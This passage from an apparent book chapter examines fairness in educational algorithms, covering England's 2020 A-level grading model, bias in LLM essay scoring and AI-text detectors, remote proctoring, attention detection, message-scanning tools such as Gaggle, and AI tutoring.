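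In theory, improving prediction does more good than expanding the service mainly when the system explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most real systems explain around 20 percent. A model that Perdomo and colleagues trained on Wisconsin's student records explained about 18 percent. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues got similar results from the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where expanding the service did even better than the theory predicted.

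The ratio applies only to finding people, and a state would also have to know whether the help works. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask, for example, whether prediction in Wisconsin would raise graduation rates more than spending on teacher training or better buildings. Their model also assumes that a false alarm does no harm, which may not have been true of Racine's separate classrooms.

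## Scoring essays and assigning grades

A counselor can ignore a dropout score, but a grade goes on a student's record, and colleges and employers act on it. Software now affects grades. In 2020 a statistical model set A-level grades across England. Language models mark essays, and schools run essays through detectors that estimate whether a student or a chatbot wrote them.

### How England replaced its exams

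A-levels are the exams that English students take at about 18, and universities choose applicants largely on the results. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government canceled the exams because of the pandemic and said that the pattern of results should be similar to other years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject and to rank the students in that subject.

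The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of grades at A or better from 25.2 percent in 2019 to 37.7 percent. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although every year some students have a bad day. Ofqual also worried that some schools would be more generous than others, which would penalize students whose teachers had been careful. Research suggests that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings and, in most classes, replaced the grades.

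The method appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each school, subject and grade, the model calculated the share of students who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade or better, normally over three years. The other terms adjust for whether this year's class is stronger or weaker than those earlier ones. Ofqual divided students nationally into ten groups by their results in GCSEs, the exams they take at 16, and worked out how often each group got each A-level grade. Based on these national figures, p is the share of the school's past students who would have been expected to get that grade or better, and q is the same share for the current students. The factor r, between 0 and 1, shrinks the adjustment if many past or current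 students have no GCSE results on record.

Exam boards then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A final national adjustment shifted the cut-offs to match the predicted results for the whole country, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

### A strong student in a school with weak results

Suppose a school enters 20 students for a subject. In the past three years, 60 students took it there, and none got better than a B. All 60 were in the sixth of the ten GCSE groups, and so are 19 of the current students. The twentieth, Leila, is in the top group. In Ofqual's illustrative national table, 3.8 percent of students in the sixth group get an A or better, compared with 78.6 percent in the top group.

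All the students have GCSE results on record, so r is 1. The value of p is 3.8 percent, and q is (19 × 3.8 + 78.6) / 20, or about 7.5 percent. Since c is zero, P is about 3.7 percent, which is three-quarters of one student. This rounds to one, so if Leila's teachers rank her first, she gets an A. If they rank her second, she gets a B at best.

Leila can't get an A* unless the final national step moves her up. In the same table, 36.1 percent of students in the top group get an A*, but one such student adds only about a third of an A* to the school's allowance, which rounds to none. Her teachers may have been certain she would get an A*, but in a class of this size their grade for her had no effect. If only 60 percent of the school's past students had GCSE results on record, r would be 0.6, the allowance for an A would fall to less than half a student, and Leila would get a B.

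An exam would have given the student a chance to do better than anyone at her school had done before. The model mostly removed that chance because it used the school's past results to limit how many high grades its students could receive. It also violated individual fairness, since an equally able student at a school with better past results could have received the A* that she did not.

### Small classes

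The model could not work for very small classes, where one or two unusual students change the percentages completely. Ofqual therefore calculated an effective class size from the current and past numbers:

effective size = 1 / (0.5 / current students + 0.5 / past students)

If the effective size was below 5, students got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, they got the model's. In between, Ofqual mixed the two. Leila's class has an effective size of 30. If her school had entered 3 students this year and 9 in the past three years, the effective size would have been 4.5, and she would have kept her teachers' A*.

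The rule is statistically sensible, but it favored subjects and schools with small classes because teachers' grades were generous. For example, 72 percent of schools offering Latin had small classes in it, and the share of Latin students who got an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In psychology, where only 8 percent of schools had small classes, the gap was 0.5 points.

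### Whose grades fell

Ofqual's process lowered 39.1 percent of the A-level grades given by teachers, or about 281,000, nearly all of them by one grade. It raised 2.2 percent and left the rest unchanged. Results still rose from 2019, but more at some types of school than at others.

| Type of school | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
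| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most, probably because many of their classes are small. But they started from a much higher level, and in relative terms their share of top grades grew by about 11 percent, compared with about 10 percent at comprehensives (state schools that don't select by ability). At grade C or better, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools. The clearest losers were students at colleges, where the share of top grades hardly changed, probably because colleges often teach A-levels in large classes. A student's chance of keeping a generous grade therefore depended partly on how many others had chosen the same subject at the same school.

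### What Ofqual's equality analysis tested

Ofqual compared the 2020 grades with those of 2018 and 2019 by sex, ethnicity, first language, disability and poverty. The share of grades at A or better fell from 18.1 to 18.0 percent for students eligible for free school meals and rose from 24.2 to 25.1 percent for other students. After Ofqual adjusted for earlier exam results, most gaps between groups changed by a few hundredths of a grade. The main exception was that boys lost a small advantage over girls, which had already been shrinking. Ofqual concluded that there was "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias".

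This is a reasonable answer to whether the model widened existing gaps. But a process meets this standard if it keeps the gaps that exams produced in earlier years, whatever their cause. Ofqual itself warned that background could make little difference between GCSEs and A-levels and still matter a great deal over a whole school career. Its records also lacked free-meal information for 16 percent of entries, which probably included many from private schools, and these had the highest share of top grades.

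Comparing averages could not show the harm to Leila either. Exceptional students at weak schools are rare, so they barely affect any group's average.

Ofqual announced the grades on August 13, 2020, and students protested, many of them after losing university places. The government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades on August 17, a date confirmed by a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. Students instead got the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This still left students of careful teachers at a disadvantage compared with students of generous ones, the problem Ofqual had built the model to address.

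The model did roughly what the government had asked. If the aim is for this year's results to look like last year's, a school's past results are good evidence of how many high grades to give it. But those results may largely reflect the school's funding, staffing and intake. The main structural fault was therefore in the aim, and more accurate predictions could not have corrected it.

### How software learns to score essays

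Early essay-scoring programs relied on surface features of the writing. Developers now often take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and train it further on essays that people have already marked. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a typical example, a version of Google's openly available Gemma 3 model that he had trained on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model learned to produce the score that human raters had given each essay, based on the scoring guide, the topic and the essay itself.

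Gayed then had the model mark 12,100 other TOEFL essays on eight topics not used in its training. At least two trained raters had marked each essay, with a third if they disagreed by more than a point, and the public data place each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model matched that band for 78 percent of the essays and was off by two bands on only two. It did about equally well on every topic. In a 2023 study, GPT-3 agreed with the raters much less on the same essays.

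Agreement with human raters can't show whether the raters were right. Suppose two students argue equally well about school uniforms. One writes "she be late on Mondays", which in African American Language means that she is habitually late. The raters treat the verb as an error and give the essay a 3 instead of a 4. A model trained on their scores also gives it a 3. Because the model matches the raters' scores for Black and white students alike, it would pass any parity audit that counts disagreement with them as error. A comparison of average scores would show a gap, but the company could reply that its software had measured a real difference in writing.

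Test makers have corrected some judgments of this kind. Madaio and colleagues recount that older standardized tests asked about polo and regattas, and that the usual remedy was to compare how groups did on each question and choose questions that met a standard of fairness. In an essay, the judgment about good English affects the whole mark, so there is no separate question to remove.

### First language, race and dialect

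The essays in Gayed's study came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 first languages. The model was not given the writers' first languages, but within each band it scored European writers 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than East Asian writers on a five-point scale. An audit of overall agreement would not have revealed this gap.

| First language | Model agreed with raters, all essays | Top-band essays the model marked down |
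|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 14.4% |
| French | 75.9% | 20.7% |
| Korean | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 42.5% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 48.4% |

The model's overall agreement was slightly higher for Japanese writers than for German ones, but it marked down almost half of the best Japanese essays and only a seventh of the best German ones. The overall figures don't show this difference because most Japanese essays were in the medium band, where the model usually scored them correctly. It also placed 52 percent of the low-band essays by European writers in a higher band, compared with 34 percent of those by East Asian writers.

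Gayed gives two possible explanations. The bands are wide, so the German essays in the top band may really have been better than the Japanese ones. Or the model may respond to sentence patterns or typical mistakes that have little to do with what the test is meant to measure. The public data can't settle this because they leave out the raters' exact scores. Gayed rules out the number of training essays from each group as a cause, because Korean and Spanish writers were about equally represented, yet the model scored Korean writers lower than average for their band and Spanish writers higher.

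An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed summarizes, had a similar result for German speakers. They trained GPT-3.5 on essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers. The test set was small, with as few as four essays in some categories.

Most of the evidence on race comes from telling the model the student's race. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a GPT model that marked the same third-grade essay twice, with "White" changed to "Black" in the instructions. The model gave the "White" student a higher score and gave the two students different feedback. One demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how large the difference usually is. A study of ChatGPT 3.5, described in the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial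 Learning* (2025), found that the model gave lower scores when the instructions mentioned a low income or an underperforming school. The scores also depended on which students came earlier in the conversation.

Schools could prevent some of this by not giving the software such information. But *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models pick up signs of a writer's background from style alone. There is little evidence on how dialect affects grades. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of mainstream English. This makes lower essay marks likely, but the study didn't measure them. The models in these grading studies were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may agree more closely with human raters, but they would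 then also follow the raters' view of correct English more closely.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Once students could have a chatbot write their essays, schools began to use detectors, which estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Many rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each word. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple sentences.

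In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on TOEFL essays written by people. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly labeled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. A second-language student who had written an essay without AI could therefore have lowered the chance of being flagged by having ChatGPT revise it.

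Some AI detectors still flag honest work very often. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT was released. Six detectors flagged at least 88 percent of the manuscripts, three flagged between 17 and 25 percent, and four flagged fewer than 1 percent.

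Editing by native speakers raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. The study has no comparison with native writers, so it does not measure a gap between groups. It also doesn't report how much AI text the four detectors with few false alarms would catch, which matters because a detector that never flagged anything would make no false alarms. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

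The products that schools buy do much better on longer texts. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, replied to the 2023 finding by saying that its tool treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only on texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Pangram, a competitor, compared the two products on texts of more than 300 words. It reported that Turnitin's false-alarm rate was 1.4 percent for second-language writers and 1.3 percent for native speakers, while its own was 0.02 percent and zero. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that an outside study found near-zero errors for Pangram on medium and long passages, though the excerpted results are not split by first language.

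At their false-positive rates, Turnitin would wrongly flag about 140 of 10,000 long essays that second-language writers wrote without AI, and Pangram would wrongly flag about 2. The gap between groups that made AI detectors a standard example of bias has therefore almost closed for long texts and good products, but it may remain for short answers and at schools that use free tools.

Even a more accurate AI detector gives only a score, which neither the student nor the teacher can check, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. A flagged student then has to show that she wrote her own essay, and an international student whose visa depends on staying enrolled has more to lose. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI-generated text.

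The case study *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) treats second-language academic writing as a style of its own, with recurring features that make it predictable. Language courses often teach set phrases for introducing a claim or summarizing evidence. A student who has learned these phrases well may look suspicious to an AI detector because she writes the way she was taught.

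### The teacher as the alternative

Many people defend automated grading by pointing out that teachers are biased too. The fair comparison is between the software and the person who would otherwise mark the essay. In an experiment published in 2020 by the education researcher David Quinn, teachers read the same piece of second-grade writing, with details that suggested either a Black or a white author. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to rate it at or above grade level when the author seemed to be Black. The difference disappeared when teachers used a scoring guide with specific criteria. Ofqual also cites research suggesting that teachers may underpredict the grades of high-achieving students from poor families.

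Software has advantages here. Gayed's model gives an essay the same score every time, and he could check it on 12,100 essays, which no school could do with a teacher. A company can also correct a model once for everyone who uses it. But Eynon observes in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education* that very few companies mention checks for bias when they advertise their products.

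The comparison should also include scale. A biased teacher marks perhaps a hundred students a year, and those students have other teachers, whose biases may differ. If a whole state uses the same model, a student faces the same bias in every class. Quinn's result suggests that the best alternative to the software may be a teacher with a clear, inexpensive scoring guide.

On a structural view, comparing software with teachers does not test the grading standard they share. If both take a point off for "she be late", the software looks no worse than the teacher, even though neither may be judging how well the student argues. A better check would give readers two versions of the same essay, one in African American Language and one in mainstream English, and ask them to rate only the argument. If the ratings differ, the standard is affecting a judgment it should not affect. A school could run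 the same test on its software in an afternoon.

### Whether to teach the standard

Some students may be better off if schools insist on mainstream English, as the American educator Lisa Delpit argued in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). She wrote that schools have a "culture of power", with rules for speaking, writing and behaving that middle-class children learn at home. Teachers who avoid correcting Black or poor children out of respect for the children's own voices may leave them without the skills that colleges and employers demand. Delpit wanted teachers to teach the rules openly and to tell students that the rules are arbitrary and reflect who holds power.

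She starts from much the same observation as Bourdieu, that schools reward what some children learn at home, but she concludes that schools should teach it to everyone else. This is a strong objection to any proposal that software should ignore dialect. A student who gets high marks for essays an employer would reject has been poorly served, and the student's parents may reasonably prefer a stricter grader.

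But Delpit's argument supports teaching, and a low score teaches very little. The argument would support software that explains which rule the student broke and when the rule matters. It doesn't justify lowering the mark for a history argument because of a verb form, unless the assignment was meant to test mainstream English. Penalizing errors is easier to defend on the TOEFL, which does test English, but the raters and the model still have to distinguish mistakes from harmless differences in how people organize an argument.

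Mastering the standard may also help less than Delpit hoped. Teachers in Quinn's study rated identical writing differently, which fits Rosa and Flores's claim that people judge language partly by who is using it. If every student adapts, the standard also becomes harder to question, much as families who move to better suburbs help keep them better.

A school can act on both concerns by giving two marks, one for the argument and one for mainstream grammar and spelling. Students would still learn what employers expect, and a teacher could see whether the software had lowered the argument mark because of grammar or spelling.

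## Monitoring students' behaviour, emotions and messages

Unlike essay scorers, monitoring software evaluates things students never meant to hand in, such as where they look during a test, their expressions in a lecture or a late-night message to a friend. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, a national survey from summer 2025, found that 89 percent of teachers and 87 percent of high school students said their school tracked students' online activity, compared with 50 percent of parents. Among teachers at schools that monitor, 39 percent said the monitoring continued outside school hours, and 29 percent said it covered students' own devices.

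### Remote exam proctoring

Remote proctoring software monitors students who take exams at home. It records the student through her webcam and often her microphone, locates her face, and marks moments in the recording when she does something its designers consider suspicious, such as looking away from the screen, leaving the frame or talking. An instructor can review those moments and decide whether to accuse her of cheating.

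Remote proctoring software spread quickly in the pandemic. Madaio and colleagues cite a report that one company, Proctorio, had administered 2.5 million exams, ten times as many as in the same period a year earlier. Schools kept using such software after they reopened. In *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), 35 percent of the 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 surveyed said their school used it. In the same study's survey of parents, Black and Hispanic parents were more worried than white parents about most of the school technologies covered, but about 60 percent of each group were concerned about proctoring.

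A parity audit of proctoring would check whether the software tracks every student's face equally well. Madaio and colleagues cite research on other face-analysis software, which performed particularly poorly on Black women. If proctoring software has the same weakness, it may lose track of a Black student's face and report that she has left her seat. This research is a good reason to test proctoring products, but it doesn't measure how often they make this mistake.

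Such an audit is hard to complete. A college can count the flags in each group, which tests independence. To test separation, it would have to compare how often honest students in each group are flagged, but it doesn't know who was honest. Instructors investigate mainly the students whom the software flags, so the college's record of who cheated depends partly on the software.

Software that tracks every face equally well can still flag students whose honest behavior counts as suspicious. Madaio and colleagues mention neurodivergent and disabled students, and students who look after children. If a student has a tic that turns her head about once a minute, the software could record each movement correctly and flag her about sixty times in an hour. Like the building without wheelchair access, it is designed for a body that not everyone has.

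Madaio and colleagues treat this harm as separate from accuracy, but it is partly a different kind of accuracy problem, because the software measures head movements while the college wants to know about cheating. A tool that could measure cheating itself would clear this student, but a webcam can't do that. Even a perfect tool would leave a camera running in her bedroom. If the college let students use their notes in the exam, it would have less need for the software or the camera.

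### Detecting attention and emotion

Attention and emotion detectors use similar equipment, but the results usually change the teaching. A camera, and sometimes a microphone or smartwatch, records the student. A model assigns a score or one of a few labels that researchers chose in advance, such as bored, confused, frustrated or engaged. A tutoring program may respond with a hint or a reminder to concentrate, or a dashboard may show the teacher which students seem inattentive.

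*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) is a good example of current parity work on these tools. It uses data from 57 students in nine kinds of class activity, from lectures to robotics experiments. Cameras recorded the students' faces, and smartwatches recorded their heart rate and movement. Expert raters scored each student's attention from 1 to 5 every second, and the average of their scores served as the label.

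The researchers trained their models on 39 students, used 9 to adjust them and tested them on another 9. On the test students, a model that combined faces and smartwatch data was off by 0.283 points on average. A model that used only faces was off by 0.287, and one that used only smartwatch data by 0.313. Predicting the average training score for every student gave an error of 0.312, so the best model reduced the error by only about 9 percent. Predicting the average does well because the raters gave most moments a score between 2 and 3.

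Fragkiadakis and colleagues then tried to equalize the errors between groups by adding a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (error of the worst-served group − error of the best-served group)

λ sets how heavily the gap counts. The researchers picked values that narrowed the gap among the 9 adjustment students without much loss of accuracy, and trained each model ten times from different random starting points.

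| Gap in average error | Adjustment students | Test students |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, no penalty | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Gender, with penalty | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Age, no penalty | 0.105 | 0.126 |
| Age, with penalty | 0.093 | 0.150 |

The penalty narrowed both gaps among the students used to choose it but widened them among the test students. When the researchers divided the 57 students in ten different ways, the age penalty narrowed the gap among the students used to choose it in nine divisions, but among the test students in only two. The main test set had three men and one person from the oldest age group, so a single student could change the result. Fragkiadakis and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume such fairness gains will carry over. A school should therefore ask a vendor which students it used to show that its product is fair.

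The study could not compare races. Software had guessed each student's gender, age and ethnicity from the images, and it classed about 95 percent of the students as white.

A structural assessment of the same model would begin with its labels, which came from raters who could see only how attentive a student looked. A student who listens best while staring at her desk may get a low score, and an accurate model will reproduce that score. If this happens equally often to men and women, the gender gap stays at zero. The recordings came with the students' own reports of their attention, but the researchers left these out. Comparing them with the raters' scores would have been an easy way to test whether looking attentive is the same as being attentive.

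Fragkiadakis and colleagues showed that their system takes about 51 milliseconds per estimate on a powerful Nvidia chip, fast enough for a live classroom, but they don't say what a teacher should do when it flags a student with a low score. That omission is normal for a technical study, but Wisconsin's dropout scores show what can happen when a school system also doesn't specify how to respond.

It is also unclear whether the usual responses would help. Madaio and colleagues point out that even if engaged students learn more, pushing a bored student to look engaged may not teach her anything. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, note that there is still no strong evidence that such systems help. They also cite research in which students who were uncomfortable being monitored changed their behavior to please or deceive the system, which would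 make its estimates worse.

Han and colleagues showed 132 Australian university students videos of six imaginary systems. The researchers expected students to mind gaze tracking less than emotion detection, but students disliked both. The students did value targeted help, and they preferred hints from software to a visit from the teacher, partly because they found it embarrassing to get help in front of classmates. Among six ethical concerns, they ranked autonomy and privacy first, ahead of accuracy and fairness. People may react differently to a system they use every day than to a video. Still, no parity audit measures what these students objected to most. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in schools, with narrow exceptions.

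### Points for good behavior

ClassDojo is an app for awarding points to students for good behavior. The teacher decides what counts as good behavior and records it, so the app involves no prediction. Madaio and colleagues include it because they think that, like emotion detection, it is used to watch students and steer them toward a norm, much as Foucault described. The points also create a record that a developer could later use to train a model.

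A school could compare the behaviour points that different groups receive, and a large gap would deserve an explanation. But it couldn't calculate an error rate, because the only record of how a child behaved is the teacher's judgment. Equal totals wouldn't be enough to show that the system is fair either. Suppose a teacher gives points for staying seated, and a boy with ADHD rarely earns them. She could make up the difference with points for kindness, but he would still fail at the same thing every day.

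Madaio and colleagues worry that ClassDojo will record the existing patterns of American school discipline, which has led to higher suspension rates for some racial groups. They cite a 2017 survey in which 62 percent of LGBTQ+ students reported discriminatory policies or practices at their school, such as stricter punishment for public displays of affection. But they give no counts of ClassDojo points by race, disability or sexual orientation, so their criticism of the app itself is an inference, though a reasonable one. Teachers also praise and scold without software, but the app adds a lasting record, which a school could delete at the end of each term.

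### From a message to an alert

Software that scans messages can have much more serious consequences. Written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025) describe tools that scan everything students write, search for and send on school devices and accounts, and flag words related to violence, self-harm or bullying. Gaggle, one of the main vendors, also employs moderators who read students' messages around the clock, according to *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, a lawyer's newsletter (Jackson, 2026). The alerts go to school officials and, in some places, to the police.

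Vendors keep their error rates private, so the best figures come from districts that keep their own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports data obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. Students who had kept copies could show that the pictures were harmless. The district later changed the settings to reduce such alerts.

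The Lawrence figure is the share of alerts that were wrong. It isn't a false-alarm rate, which would require knowing how many harmless messages the software scanned. The difference matters because real emergencies are rare. Suppose students write a million messages, 20 of which show real danger, and a scanner catches 18 of these and wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. That produces about 100 false alarms, so about 85 percent of its alerts are wrong. If it flagged one harmless message in 100,000, there would be about 10 false alarms, and most alerts would be right. Better software could therefore spare many students and staff from false alarms.

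Better software might not have protected a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested in August 2023. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans, in a chat linked to her school email account. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that same morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

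Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A Tennessee law passed in 2023, however, requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A scanner that recognized jokes might have spared this girl, but while the law gives schools so little discretion, any alert about violent words puts pressure on a principal to call the police.

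### Who gets scanned and who gets punished

A scanner can make errors at the same rate for everyone and still harm some students more, because it scans more of what they write. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reported that 71 percent of teachers said their school monitored school-issued devices and 16 percent said it monitored personal ones. Students who can't afford a computer therefore probably get more monitoring. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, whoever wrote it, and that a student with her own laptop writes 1,000 messages a year on school accounts while a student who has only the school's laptop writes 5,000. An audit of error rates per message would find no difference between them, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10 percent for the first student and 39 percent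 for the second.

According to the journalist Quintessa Williams, civil rights advocates also warn that schools with many Black or poor students are more likely to use these tools. This is an allegation, so it is weaker evidence than a count of schools would be.

The scanner may also be less accurate on some students' language. Madaio and colleagues report that hate-speech detectors on social media have wrongly flagged text containing LGBTQ-related words more often than other text, and have rated African American Language as more toxic. School scanners may share these faults, but tests of social media software can't establish that.

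Surveys give some evidence of which students get into trouble because of monitoring. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023) found that students with disability support plans reported being disciplined more as a result of monitoring, and that schools disciplined LGBTQ+ students more than their peers. Some LGBTQ+ students also had their sexual orientation or gender identity revealed without their consent. Laird and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ students were still disproportionately harmed a year later. Jackson writes that 29 to 30 percent of LGBTQ students in monitored schools reported being outed in this way. That figure may be too high if it comes from the center's surveys, because the center's 2025 questions on the consequences of monitoring cover other students at the school as well as the person answering.

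CLASP's *Dangerous Data* (2024) cites a survey in which 44 percent of teachers knew of students whom police had contacted because of device monitoring. Laird and colleagues report that police involvement has fallen since 2022, and *Hand in Hand* found no increase in 2025.

A newer concern is that monitoring could lead immigration officers to students. The Emancipator's *Watched* (2026) reports that in the center's 2025 survey, 7 percent of students and 6 percent of teachers said that immigration enforcement had contacted a student because of something a monitoring tool flagged. Several respondents may have had the same student in mind, so these figures are not the share of students contacted. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* reports that police departments have also searched school security footage to help with immigration enforcement, in some cases without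 the district's knowledge.

### The case for scanning

Companies and school officials say scanning saves lives. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member, Anne Costello, defended it as a trade "for the greater good". Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems, another vendor, says its software helps understaffed schools act early instead of punishing students later. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, the software picked up a threat that two students had typed about a teacher and then deleted. Staff intervened within minutes, according to a student journalist at the school.

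If even a few of these alerts prevented a suicide, many parents would accept some embarrassing mistakes in return. But counting alerts can't establish whether they did, since a friend or teacher might have noticed the same student anyway. The digital rights group EFF says that no comprehensive or independent study has shown that this software makes students safer. It also cites research by RAND, a policy institute, as showing that the software may do more harm than good. Jackson, apparently describing the same research, says that it found only scant evidence that the tools prevent suicide, which is different from evidence that they do harm.

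Polk County, Florida, has over 100,000 students, and its schools received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law that allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation. A defender of Gaggle could say that it rescued 72 students, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. To decide between these views, researchers would have to compare how these students were doing a year later with how similar students were doing in districts without a scanner.

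Bennett's remark about understaffed schools can also support the structural critique. A school with too few counselors may buy a scanner, which then finds more students who need counseling. Gaggle flagged Natasha Torkzaban, a Lawrence graduate, for editing a friend's essay that contained the words "mental health". She described the software as "a new and shiny solution of AI" for a deep-rooted problem. Madaio and colleagues add that buying such software lets a school argue that it has acted on shootings, even with little evidence that the software prevents them.

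### What a more accurate scanner would leave

Better software would probably remove most alerts about homework and art, and some about jokes. If it handled dialect and LGBTQ-related words well, it would also remove false alarms that mainly affect particular groups.

Equal accuracy across groups would not protect a student whose messages the software classifies correctly. Suppose a girl writes to a friend that she is in love with another girl and feels hopeless. A scanner that makes no errors alerts the school, a counselor calls home, and her parents learn something she had chosen not to tell them. The alert was accurate and may have been necessary, but the harm depends on whom the school calls and what it tells them. A more accurate scanner could also help immigration officers find a student if they have access to its alerts.

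*Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) discusses a different design, in which schools block harmful websites but stop scanning and sending alerts. This would reduce unwanted contact with the police, but schools would lose some of their ability to watch and control students, so they have a reason to resist it. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization that has sued for a district's monitoring records, reports that Lightspeed's Bennett has also said federal law requires schools to monitor their devices. Even if she is right, a school has some choice over who receives an alert and what they do with it.

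Blocking also requires someone to decide what is harmful. In Laird and colleagues' survey, about seven in ten students and teachers at schools with filters said the filters had blocked material students needed for an assignment. Both groups also said filters were more likely to block material about sexual orientation, transgender students and reproductive health. Filters can enforce a norm against the same students even without involving the police.

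Students rarely have a say in these choices. In Lawrence, administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle, but nine current and former students allege in a lawsuit filed in August 2025 that the district never honored the agreement. The district later switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it, and took months to answer the student journalists' requests for records about the change. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the district to hand over the records and pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The court has scheduled a jury trial on the surveillance itself for January 2027.

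## Tutoring software and the gap between richer and poorer students

Many parents would pay for a tutor if they could, whereas few students want software that reads their messages. Software that tutors anyone for almost nothing is therefore the hardest kind for critics of structural injustice to object to, because it could do the most for students whose parents can't pay for a tutor.

Schools Week reports that in 2024–25, 25.6 percent of disadvantaged pupils in England got at least a grade 5, a "strong pass", in English and math at GCSE, compared with 52.8 percent of other pupils. England's government wants schools to have AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027. It says the tools could reach up to 450,000 children a year on free school meals, with support "often only available to a privileged few".

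Adaptive tutors choose among problems and hints that people wrote in advance. A chatbot tutor runs on a large language model, so it can also discuss the mistake a student has just made.

### How a useful tool can leave a gap in place

Kizilcec and Lee assume that "the innovation is beneficial in general", which leaves open who benefits most. Suppose richer students average 60 on a test and poorer students 40, and every student then gets the same tutor. Even if both groups' scores rise, the gap between them could grow.

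| | Gain, richer | Gain, poorer | New averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing gap | 6 | 12 | 66 and 52 | 14 |
| Constant gap | 10 | 10 | 70 and 50 | 20 |
| Widening gap | 12 | 6 | 72 and 46 | 26 |

Kizilcec and Lee call the constant gap "equality" and the closing gap "equity." An audit that compared gains would find nothing wrong with the constant gap, although the poorer students are as far behind as before. If the groups are the same size, the constant gap also has the highest average gain, 10 points against 9 in the other cases, so a district that cared only about the average would prefer it to the case that helps poorer students most.

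The harm from the widening gap depends on what the scores are used for. Six extra points in reading are worth having for their own sake. But if a college admits a fixed number of students by score, the poorer students are now less likely to get in than before, even though they know more.

Tutoring software may also do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to the chatbot GPT-4, as Oreopoulos and Low (2026) recount in *One Click Away*. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without the chatbot. A version that only guided students avoided this harm.

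### Who gained in recent trials

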